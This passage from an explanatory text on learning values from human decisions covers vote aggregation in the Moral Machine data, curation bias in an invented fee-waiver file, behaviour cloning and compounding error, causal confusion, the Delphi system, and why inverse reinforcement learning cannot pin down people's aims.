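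Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome *x* by 23 features, such as the number of doctors or dogs who would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each voter *i* has a list of weights, β<sub>i</sub>, one for every feature. The model assumes that the voter's utility for *x* varies randomly around the weighted sum β<sub>i</sub> · x, following a normal distribution with variance ½. The probability that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is then

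P(x over z) = Φ(β<sub>i</sub> · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if *x* is ahead by 1, it is 84 percent. For each voter, the researchers look for the weights that make that person's actual answers most probable. They average the weights over all voters, and the car chooses the outcome with the highest score under the average. They also prove that plurality, the Borda count and many other common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, would accept the same choice.

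Averaging the individual models lets a car decide in a split second, but the result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60 people favour A by 1 point and 40 favour B by 2 points. A's average lead is (60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100 = −0.2, so the car chooses B even though most people favour A. To check how much this matters, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods agreed in 98.2 percent of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten.

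That check shows that averaging loses little, but it can't show whether the individual models were accurate. Each voter had judged only about 14 dilemmas, so many different sets of 23 weights would usually fit a person's answers equally well. In a simulation with just ten features, the learned models picked the right winner 84 percent of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92 percent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. But if thousands of hurried visitors only counted the people in each picture, averaging would not remove that shared error.

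Collecting more answers from fewer people avoids some of these problems. In a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared organizations that might receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

The curator also chooses what counts as a single decision-maker. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the Moral Machine data too, but fits one set of weights per country and treats each country as one voter. A country of a million people counts for as much as one of a billion. That may be suitable for an agreement between governments, but it would be odd for a car sold in only one country.

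Curators who don't build individual models often keep only the majority's answer, which discards more information. In the kidney study, 99.2 percent of responses to one pair favoured Patient A, compared with 52.9 percent for another pair. A record of majority labels lists "Patient A" for both, even though participants changed their answers to the second pair so often that another week's responses might have reversed the result. Boerstler and colleagues also warn that aggregation can dilute minority opinions. If the same 40 percent of deciders are outvoted every time, a machine trained on majority labels learns nothing from their answers.

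Even the full counts can leave unclear how a disagreement arose. The fee committee granted 10 of the 20 requests from people with both hardship and earlier lateness. Perhaps every member was torn and the result depended on the day, or perhaps two members took turns, one always granting such requests and the other always refusing them. Torn members may need more information about applicants, whereas members with opposite policies have a dispute that somebody should settle. The file looks the same either way unless it shows who decided each request, which is easy to record at the time and hard to reconstruct later.

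### Removing ten waivers

Suppose the office hires a curator to tidy the fee file before it trains a model. The curator thinks people who have paid late before shouldn't get waivers, and so deletes the ten waivers for applicants with both hardship and earlier lateness, believing they are mistakes.

| Facts of the request (invented data) | Granted before the deletion | Granted after it |
|---|---|---|
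| Hardship, no earlier lateness | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Neither | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Earlier lateness only | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All requests | 58 of 100 (58%) | 48 of 90 (53%) |

The overall grant rate falls by only five points, so someone checking the totals might not notice the error. But for applicants with both hardship and earlier lateness, the rate falls from 50 percent to 0, because the curator overlooked the two waivers they received. They now do worse than late payers who are not in hardship, so a model could learn that hardship counts against a late payer, which neither the committee nor the curator believes.

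The deletion also breaks the tie between the four rules that had each matched 74 of the 100 rulings. "Waive the fee for people in hardship who have not paid late before" and "waive it for anyone who has not paid late before" still match 74 rulings, now out of 90. The two rules that would help late payers in hardship match only 64. A developer who received the tidied file would see good evidence against leniency and could not tell that the curator's deletion had produced it.

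The damage comes from choosing entries by the decision they record. If the curator had deleted all 20 requests in the group, the file would contain no direct evidence about such applicants, but the remaining entries wouldn't be slanted against them. Among the other applicants, hardship raises the odds of a waiver from even to 9 to 1, and earlier lateness lowers them from even to 1 to 9. A model that multiplies these effects would predict even odds for an applicant with both, which matches what the committee did, though real data would rarely fit so neatly. Changing the ten grants to refusals would be worse than deleting them, because the file would then show 20 refusals out of 20 instead of 10 out of 10, which is stronger evidence that the committee refuses such applicants.

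The curator may still be right about the ten waivers. If they broke a policy the committee had a duty to follow, a model trained on them would learn to break it too. But the committee may have had discretion and used it for people whose hardship was severe. The curator could mark the entries as disputed, note the reason, and leave them in the file, so a developer can train a model with and without them and compare the results. The curator could also ask the committee why it granted the waivers.

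## Copying the decisions by imitation learning

A model can learn from the curated fee file by behaviour cloning. The model receives the facts of a request and returns a probability for each possible decision, and training adjusts it to make the recorded decision more probable. When the model is a language model and both the facts and the decision are text, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

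The usual measure of error is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual decision. If the model predicts a waiver with 90 percent probability, its loss is 0.11 when the committee granted the request and 2.30 when the committee refused. Take the 40 applicants in hardship who had never paid late, 36 of whom got the waiver. If the model gives each of them a probability *p* of a waiver, its total loss is

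L(p) = −36 log p − 4 log(1 − p).

This loss is smallest where 36/p = 4/(1 − p), so p = 0.9, which is the committee's grant rate. The same calculation gives 0.5 for applicants with neither hardship nor earlier lateness, 0.5 for those with both, and 0.1 for those with earlier lateness only. An overconfident model that predicted 0.99 for the 40 applicants would have an average loss of 0.47 on them instead of 0.33, even though a waiver is still the more likely outcome.

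The office then has to turn these probabilities into decisions. It could decide each case at random with those odds, which preserves the committee's overall grant rate of 58 percent, but two people with identical facts may get different answers for no reason. Most developers would instead take the likelier decision every time. All 40 applicants in hardship with a clean history, who had a 90 percent chance, then get the waiver. The 20 whose only recorded fact is earlier lateness, who had a 10 percent chance, are all refused, although the committee made an exception for two of them.

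Always taking the likelier decision agrees with 54 of the committee's 60 rulings on these two groups, while drawing lots would agree with about 49. So a developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer a policy that is more extreme than the committee's. The problem is worse for the 40 evenly split requests, because their outcome depends on whether the model's estimated probability of a grant happened to end up at 0.501 or 0.499 after training. The office's overall grant rate could be 40, 60 or 80 percent as a result. It would be more sensible to send those requests to a person.

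### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

Good predictions on past cases are enough only if the model goes on to meet similar cases. In driving, though, each action affects what the driver sees next. Suppose a model trained to copy expert drivers steers slightly too far to the left. Experts rarely end up there, so the record has few examples of how to get back. The model's next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and the car moves further from the situations in the record. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

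Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how much worse than the expert a copy can perform. Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the copy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. The copy's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most about T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that bound is 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step.

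*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation that assumes the copy never recovers from its first mistake. The copy makes that mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup> and then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over all 100 steps, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. The chance of making any mistake is under 10 percent, but when a mistake does happen, it loses about half the steps on average.

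In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The copy drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds those answers to the record, retrains the copy and repeats the process, so the record comes to include what the expert would do on the wrong side of the lane. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that this helps when an expert could recover from a bad action. If one wrong action adds at most μ to the total cost once the expert takes over, the excess cost grows with μT instead of T². With μ = 1 and an error rate of 0.001 in the situations the copy reaches, the bound in the example falls to about 0.1. But a wrong action that ruins everything after it can make μ as large as T, and then DAgger has no guaranteed advantage.

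DAgger also needs an expert whom the developer can still ask about new situations, so it could work with a sitting committee but not with the judges of 1927.

Theorists seem to disagree about whether the error must grow with the square of the task's length. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learning method there is some task on which the expected loss is at least proportional to |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations, T is the task's length and N is the number of demonstrations. This is because the learner can only guess in situations that never came up in training. The bound holds even if the learner can question the expert along the way, so DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. Foster and colleagues, however, prove that behaviour cloning with log loss can have an error that doesn't depend on the task's length.

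Both results are correct, because they rest on different assumptions. Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow an unrelated rule at every step, so what the learner saw at step 3 reveals nothing about step 4. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner considers, and, for their most favourable results, that what the learner picks up at one step carries over to the others. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss is then at most proportional to

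R log|Π| / N,

where R is the most that a whole run of the task can be worth and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length T doesn't appear. If every step can be worth up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the expert may also use a separate rule at each step, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, so log|Π| grows with T as well and the bound is back to T². Doubling the length of a task can therefore leave the guaranteed loss unchanged, double it or quadruple it.

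Foster and colleagues tested the favourable case with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, and found that longer runs didn't make the copies worse when total reward was scaled to the same range. But they prove that an expert who decides identical cases differently, as the fee committee does, can bring back the T² growth when every step counts towards the total reward. They also accept that copies trained only on recordings are probably unstable in practice, in ways that current theory is too coarse to explain.

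Most of this matters little for the fee committee. Each request is a single decision, so T = 1 and the bound is ε. A wrong refusal harms one applicant, but it doesn't change the facts of the next request. Many records of value judgments are like this, including most moderation logs and collections of moral verdicts.

Compounding error matters when later decisions depend on earlier ones. Suppose an AI agent mediates a dispute between neighbours over several weeks and makes a careless promise on the first day. It then has to decide how to handle a promise that no mediator in the record would have made. Errors can also compound within a single written ruling, because a language model produces it piece by piece and each piece depends on the text so far. If a draft award mistakenly states that the client never approved the extra work, the rest of the award may follow logically from that false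 statement. Separate decisions also become linked if a developer later retrains the model on its own rulings.

### Cues that merely accompany a decision

A copy can also predict the record well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the light and braking almost always occur together, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This fails on the road because the light comes on only after somebody brakes. The second network drives well even though it has less information.

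This is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls it the latching problem, and attributes both the light and the braking to a common cause, the hazard that made the driver brake.

There is evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. De Haan and colleagues cite results from a realistic driving game in which one copy was given the car's recent path and another was not. The copy with the extra information predicted held-out recordings better, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot. In their own experiments, they gave copies the expert's previous action in five simulated tasks, and performance fell in all five. In the game Pong, the copy given previous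 actions had a lower prediction error but a worse score.

The fee file could easily contain such a cue. Suppose a clerk opens a refund reference for each applicant as soon as the committee grants a waiver, and the reference number ends up among the recorded facts. A model could predict the old rulings almost perfectly by checking for a number. New applicants don't have one yet, so it would refuse them all. Testing the model on old requests held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the granted ones have numbers too. Less obvious cues are more worrying. If a certain clerk tends to prepare the strongest applications, the model may learn to favour that clerk's files.

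de Haan and colleagues try to find the true causes by experiment. With *n* recorded facts there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets of causes, so they train one network that can work from any subset of the facts. They then either let different versions act and compare the total reward, or ask the expert about situations on which the versions disagree. On two simple control tasks, comparing rewards identified the right causes within tens of attempts. Questions to the expert also helped there, and took far fewer answers than DAgger, but they didn't help on the Atari games. The method works best when each fact is a separate variable, and the researchers had not yet tried it on realistic driving.

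A committee has no reward to compare, so a developer would have to question its members instead. They could rule on the same request twice, with one fact changed. Feng and colleagues' case variants would suit this well. With twenty recorded facts, there are more than a million possible sets of causes, so the developer would need to choose the questions carefully. The answers would also be harder to interpret if members changed their minds from week to week.

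### The safety case for copying people

The main safety argument for imitation is that if the people in a record would never do something disastrous, a good copy of them should hardly ever do it either. A system that searches for whatever scores best on a written goal may find a harmful plan that no person would have considered. Imitation training doesn't push a system to look for such plans.

A low average loss does not guarantee a copy good enough for the argument. Suppose a model gives 99.9 percent probability to what the expert would do and 0.1 percent to something outrageous. That adds only about 0.001 to its average log loss, too little to notice. But if the model sampled from those probabilities over a million decisions, it would make about a thousand outrageous ones.

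*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can ask the person it copies what to do when it is uncertain. It keeps many models of that person and weights them by how well they predicted the person's past actions. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose two plausible models of a committee put the chance of granting a waiver at 90 and 70 percent. The imitator grants the waiver with probability 0.7, refuses it with probability 0.1, and asks the committee with probability 0.2.

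If the plausible models include the true description of the person, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action on its own initiative, so it never takes an action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how likely an event is with the imitator in charge if it would be unlikely with the person in charge. They also prove that the imitator's questions become rare. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. Their result doesn't need this assumption, which matters for decisions that nobody can undo.

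In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run (roughly 4 percent of requests), and no client quit.

This guarantee would be hard to obtain for an actual committee. It requires the committee's true policy to be among the imitator's models, as the travel agent's was by construction. One way to make that likely is to include every computer program below some time limit, but there are far too many to check in practice. The imitator also needs someone to ask, so an archive alone is not enough.

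A system that imitates past decisions inherits the deciders' faults. A faithful copy of the Supreme Court of 1927 would have upheld forced sterilization. The copy also learns labelling errors, because it is trained to reproduce a clerk's mistake like any other decision. The safety argument for imitation covers only actions the deciders wouldn't have taken, so it gives no assurance against bad decisions they would have made.

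Imitation also limits how good the system's decisions can be, because training rewards agreement with the record and counts a decision better than the committee's as an error. A copy can leave out some of the deciders' random mistakes, as Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated judge did, but it keeps the mistakes that all the deciders share. To improve further, a machine would need some representation of what the deciders were trying to achieve.

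### Delphi

Delphi, the system that gives verdicts on briefly described actions, is the main test of behaviour cloning on moral judgments. Its developers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a record of 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from one older collection of everyday situations, and the rest from three smaller collections. The judges were crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans. The developers reworded many entries, for instance by turning statements into questions, so the record contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments.

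Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the final version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It adds newer models to the comparison.

| Model | Examples from the record | Agreement with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 30, in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |
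| Delphi | Fine-tuned on the full record | 92.8% |

The gap between 60.2 and 92.8 percent looks inflated by a difference in scoring. Judging by the detailed results in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's figure is the average share of its written answers that human raters accepted, while GPT-3's lowest figure is its average score at picking the right category. On one test, which scored both models on whether they correctly agreed or disagreed with moral statements, GPT-3 got 68.1 percent without examples and 82.2 percent with 30, against Delphi's 98.0 percent. Thirty examples can show a model how this record phrases and labels things, but they can hardly teach it morality. Some of Delphi's lead probably also comes from familiarity with the record's phrasing and labels. Delphi did less well when it had to distinguish good actions from those that are merely up to the individual, with 80.4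 percent accuracy across three categories.

Even so, Delphi did more than memorize. On 259 new situations that the researchers wrote to test changes of context, it was right 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the better version of GPT-3. It disapproved of mowing the lawn late at night, for example, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Varied circumstances in the training data seem to have mattered more than the amount of data. A smaller model trained on a mix of simple and detailed situations reached 89.7 percent accuracy, while one trained on seven times as many simple situations reached 87.1 percent.

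Delphi makes odd mistakes that people usually wouldn't. It approved of practising the drums at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It judged genocide wrong, yet found "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* attributes such errors to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions, so the mention of jobs plays a similar role to the brake light.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice, using 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right. Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of all the statements, but about 6 percent of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. They then collected new judgments on 78,131 questions that the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Retraining Delphi with these judgments cut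 the overall rejection rate to 0.7 percent.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, think that better scores can't fix what is wrong with Delphi, and they call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". The paper, which is the published version of *A Word on Machine Ethics*, raises further objections. The record mixes moral judgments with other things, such as health advice about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Short descriptions leave out circumstances that could change the verdict. And when a model combines crowdworkers' answers into a new verdict, nobody in particular is responsible for it.

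Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very close, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no such check, and the majority may be prejudiced, as they say it is against Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies have corrected moral mistakes, including slavery, through argument and dissent. A model that applies the average view gives people no way to argue back, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

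*Can Machines Learn Morality?* answers an earlier version of the critique. It compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. It also argues that conflicting judgments are a normal starting point for ethics. The philosopher John Rawls thought people should adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a method he called *reflective equilibrium*. On this view, Delphi supplies only the judgments, which principles must then correct. The 2025 version includes a first attempt at this correction, a system that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules. The system gained 3.7 percentage points on difficult, morally charged questions and lost 2.0 on the Norm Bank.

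The reply is a better defense of recording people's moral judgments than of training a model to copy them. A survey shows how many people hold each view, but Delphi gives a single verdict without showing the disagreement behind it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* also concedes that Delphi doesn't reconcile conflicting judgments as these philosophical methods require. It compares moral judgments to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, whose average may be close to the truth. But averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share.

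I think Talat and colleagues' point about argument and dissent should worry an office most, but how much depends on how people use the copy. If applicants can appeal to the committee, and the committee can overrule the model, people can still contest the average view. Jiang and colleagues themselves write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide for everyday decisions.

### What newer tests measure

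GPT-4 dates from 2023, so Delphi's lead over general-purpose models is now out of date. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 studies of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Seven had people compare moral answers from models and humans without knowing which was which, or used a similar test. Several of these seven found the models' answers at least as good as people's, especially for recent models. This is a marked improvement on GPT-3, but an answer that impresses readers may not match what a particular committee would decide.

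Agreement with a record has also become a less useful test. Three quarters of the studies compare models' verdicts with reference answers, and nearly all use fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Reasonable people disagree on many hard questions, so there may be no single correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to test whether a model's verdicts are within the range that reasonable people accept, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable. Results from studies of consistency have been discouraging. A model's grasp of moral concepts also doesn't predict whether it will act on them.

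Snoswell and colleagues' most practical complaint is that almost every test gives the model a summary in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. The fee file has the same weakness, because a clerk has reduced each applicant's letter to two facts. A model could copy the committee's rulings on those facts perfectly and still fail to notice a hospital stay mentioned on the third page of a letter.

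## Inferring the deciders' aims by inverse reinforcement learning

Suppose the fee committee grants waivers mainly to keep people out of debt. A payment plan might do that better, but a system that imitates the committee would never propose one, because the committee's file contains only grants and refusals. A system given the committee's aim could propose one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to infer such aims. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores highly, whereas the inverse method starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

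Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function to pursue. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. For example, the aim of chess fits in a sentence, but a list of what a strong player would do in every position would be too long to write out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds that learning a reward function is preferable to copying human behaviour when a machine has to outperform people, work in a new environment or be open to inspection.

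How accurate the inferred reward function has to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a developer only wants to imitate people, the function doesn't have to match people's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. It does have to match them if the developer wants to know what people value.

### From the best choice to the likelier one

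The earliest methods assumed that the expert's behaviour was the best possible and looked for the reward function under which it scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. That assumption fits the fee committee badly, because the committee granted 36 of the 40 requests from people in hardship with no earlier lateness. If it had always done what it thought best, it would have granted all 40, unless it was indifferent between granting and refusing them.

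In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If τ is a whole course of action and R(τ) is the total reward it earns, the probability that a person takes it is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′)),

where the sum runs over every course of action τ′ open to that person. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The method gets its name from a principle for choosing among probability distributions. Many distributions would reproduce the averages in the record, and this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond those averages.

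A fee request has only two possible outcomes, so the formula becomes simpler. Give a refusal a score of zero, and let *u* be the score of a grant, which is the sum of a weight for hardship and a weight for earlier lateness, each counted only if it applies. With β for how reliably the committee picks the better option, as in the Boltzmann model of choice, the formula is

P(grant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu)).

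Training adjusts the weights until the expected numbers of waivers to people in hardship and to people who had paid late before match the file, which records 46 and 12. With β = 1, weights of +2.2 for hardship and −2.2 for earlier lateness achieve this. An applicant in hardship with no earlier lateness then has u = 2.2 and a 90 percent chance of a waiver. The formula also matches the committee's grant rates for the other three groups.

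### Three committees with the same file

Nothing in the file supports the choice of β = 1 over other values, though. The formula contains only the product of β and *u*, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

| Description of the committee | β | Weight for hardship | Weight for earlier lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences, fairly erratic choices | 1 | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| Milder preferences, steadier choices | 2 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
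| Opposite preferences, and a tendency to choose what it likes least | −1 | −2.2 | +2.2 |

All three descriptions give the same probability for every ruling in the file, so no statistical test could distinguish them, even with a million more rulings at the same rates added to the original 100. Researchers call a reward function *non-identifiable* when even unlimited data can't narrow the candidates to one.

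The committee with strong preferences and the one with milder preferences agree about who deserves a waiver, so a machine would make the same decisions serving either one. But a machine that modeled the committee as self-defeating, and tried to give the members what that model implies they want, would refuse all 40 people in hardship with clean records and waive the fee for all 20 whose only recorded fact is earlier lateness. It would agree with only 6 of the committee's 60 rulings on those applicants, even though its model predicts those rulings as well as any other.

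Nobody would seriously believe that the committee was working against its own aims, but they would reject that explanation because of what they already believe about how committees behave, not because of anything in the records.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't infer a person's aims by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, though scientists often choose this way between explanations that fit equally well. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. To give the learner the best chance, they assume it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

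Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner will always turn it into that behaviour. Three such pairs of reward function and planner are especially crude. In the fee example, the committee might want nothing and make its rulings out of habit. It might want exactly the rulings it made, so that every odd refusal was a success. Or it might hate exactly those rulings and always choose what it least wants.

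In the argument about simplicity, an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the committee's behaviour has 10,000 characters. Every pair that fits the behaviour also reproduces it when run, so no such pair can be much shorter. The crude pairs add only a line or two to this program, so they are very close to the minimum length. A sensible account of the committee would probably be longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

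Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are longer. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. Another part of their argument needs much weaker assumptions. Whatever the length of the sensible account, putting a minus sign in front of both its reward function and its planner gives a new pair that produces the same behavior, has the opposite aims and is only a few characters longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from what they most want to avoid.

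People nevertheless routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. These assumptions vary somewhat between people. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people have disagreed about which answer to a choice experiment was rational.

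An office faces a less dramatic problem than a committee with reversed aims. Its members may grow stricter after several waivers in a month because they believe the office can grant only so many. The pattern then expresses a value, and a machine should keep it. But they may also grow stricter because the earlier waivers make them feel they have been too soft, which is a bias that a machine should remove. The rulings look the same in both cases, and here no shared assumption settles which explanation is right.

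### Ambiguities that matter and ambiguities that don't

Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in the intended use, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). For example, doubling all the weights doesn't change which policy is best, so that ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find the best policy.

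They identify two further changes that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person can't reveal. One is *potential shaping*, which adds points at one stage of a task and takes them back later. For example, a mediator might value anything that happens a week later at 0.9 of its present worth. If opening a hearing earns 9 extra points and ending it a week later loses 10, the mediator values that later loss at 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the mediator behaves as before.

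The other change moves reward between the possible results of a decision while keeping the average the same. Suppose half the people who receive a waiver pay their next bill on time. The committee may value a waiver at 10 points if the person then pays and 0 if not, at 0 if the person pays and 10 if not, or at 5 in both cases. The average is 5 each time, so the committee would make the same rulings.

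Neither change affects the ranking of policies as long as the machine works in the same environment as the people it learned from. But in a different office, where 90 percent of people who get a waiver pay their next bill, a waiver is worth 9 points, 1 point and 5 points under the three reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the consequences of decisions differ in enough situations, the learned reward function is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. This result depends on letting the reward vary with what happens after a decision. It is a problem for the whole approach, because one of the main reasons to want a reward function was to use it in new situations.

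A wrong model of how people choose causes further errors. But Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will still find the best options if people take the best option more often than any other in every situation, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. If the learner's β is wrong but positive, it will still rank even second-best policies correctly. But a learner that assumes people always choose perfectly has no tolerance for any departure from that assumption.

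These guarantees hold only if the learner knows how much people discount the future and how likely each consequence is. The mediator example shows why the discount matters. If a machine plans with a discount of 0.95, it values the later loss at 9.5 points instead of 9, so every hearing carries a half-point penalty. If the added points had been 900 and 1,000, the mediator's behaviour would have been the same, but the machine's penalty would have been 50 points.

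In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that however slight the error in the discount or in the probabilities of consequences, the learned reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that the two rank all policies alike. They consider this distance very large. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error of this sort would do little damage. Some error is almost certain, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

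They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. With β = 1, a committee whose only weight was +0.01 for hardship would grant 50.25 percent of requests from people in hardship, and one with a weight of −0.01 would grant 49.75 percent. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 150,000 such requests, yet a machine that maximized the first committee's reward would grant every one of them, and a machine that maximized the second's would refuse every one. Confusing the two would be a serious mistake if β were tiny rather than the weight, because the members would then care a great deal about hardship but decide carelessly. The file can't show whether this is so, because it again reveals only the product of β and the weight.

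These worst-case proofs show that some reward functions would cause large errors, but not how often real ones do. A developer could rule out strange candidates, such as a reward function that gives a mediator 900 points for opening a hearing and takes away 1,000 when it ends. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may avoid some of the bad cases, though the developer has to be sure that the true reward function is among those left.

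### Bringing in other evidence

If rulings alone don't settle the deciders' aims, one remedy is to add knowledge of people's biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review work that models how people discount the future or respond to risk. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model led to smaller ones. This is encouraging because the theory had left open whether partial improvements would help in practice. However, researchers can include only the biases they know about.

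Researchers have also tried to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the model of choice and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that the approach has serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from a single record faces the problem of the crude pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Observing people in varied environments removes other ambiguities. If the fee office began to offer payment plans and the committee then chose them over waivers, the members probably never valued waivers for their own sake. A change in the share of people who pay their next bill would help distinguish the three reward functions that all averaged 5 points. But no number of such changes could rule out the possibility that the committee is self-defeating, since a self-defeating committee would choose what it likes least in every environment.

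A developer can also fix the zero point. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward function is exactly identifiable if some known policy earns an expected reward of zero in every situation. The fee example already makes this assumption by giving every refusal a score of zero. The assumption is convenient but may be false, because members may think that refusing somebody in hardship does harm while refusing somebody who is merely forgetful does none.

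The most direct remedy is to ask the deciders. If members say that they don't regret helping people in hardship, and the developer believes them, the developer can rule out the self-defeating reading. Other kinds of feedback can help too. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They also find that most sources have similar blind spots when all the data comes from a single environment, so more kinds of data from the same office may add less than a developer hopes.

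Finally, a machine can assign probabilities to several reward functions, as Dewey's value-learning agent does. Suppose it gives 95 percent probability to the committee with strong preferences and 5 percent to the self-defeating one. The average weight for hardship is 0.95 × 2.2 − 0.05 × 2.2, or about 2.0, so the machine still favours people in hardship. Further rulings won't change these probabilities, because both descriptions predict them equally well, but a conversation with a committee member could. Armstrong and Mindermann favour staying close to agnostic in some settings, since a machine with a wrong model of people's aims can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. This seems the right default for irreversible decisions, but it helps less with routine ones that the office has to make the same day.

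### Learning how much weight people give to each value

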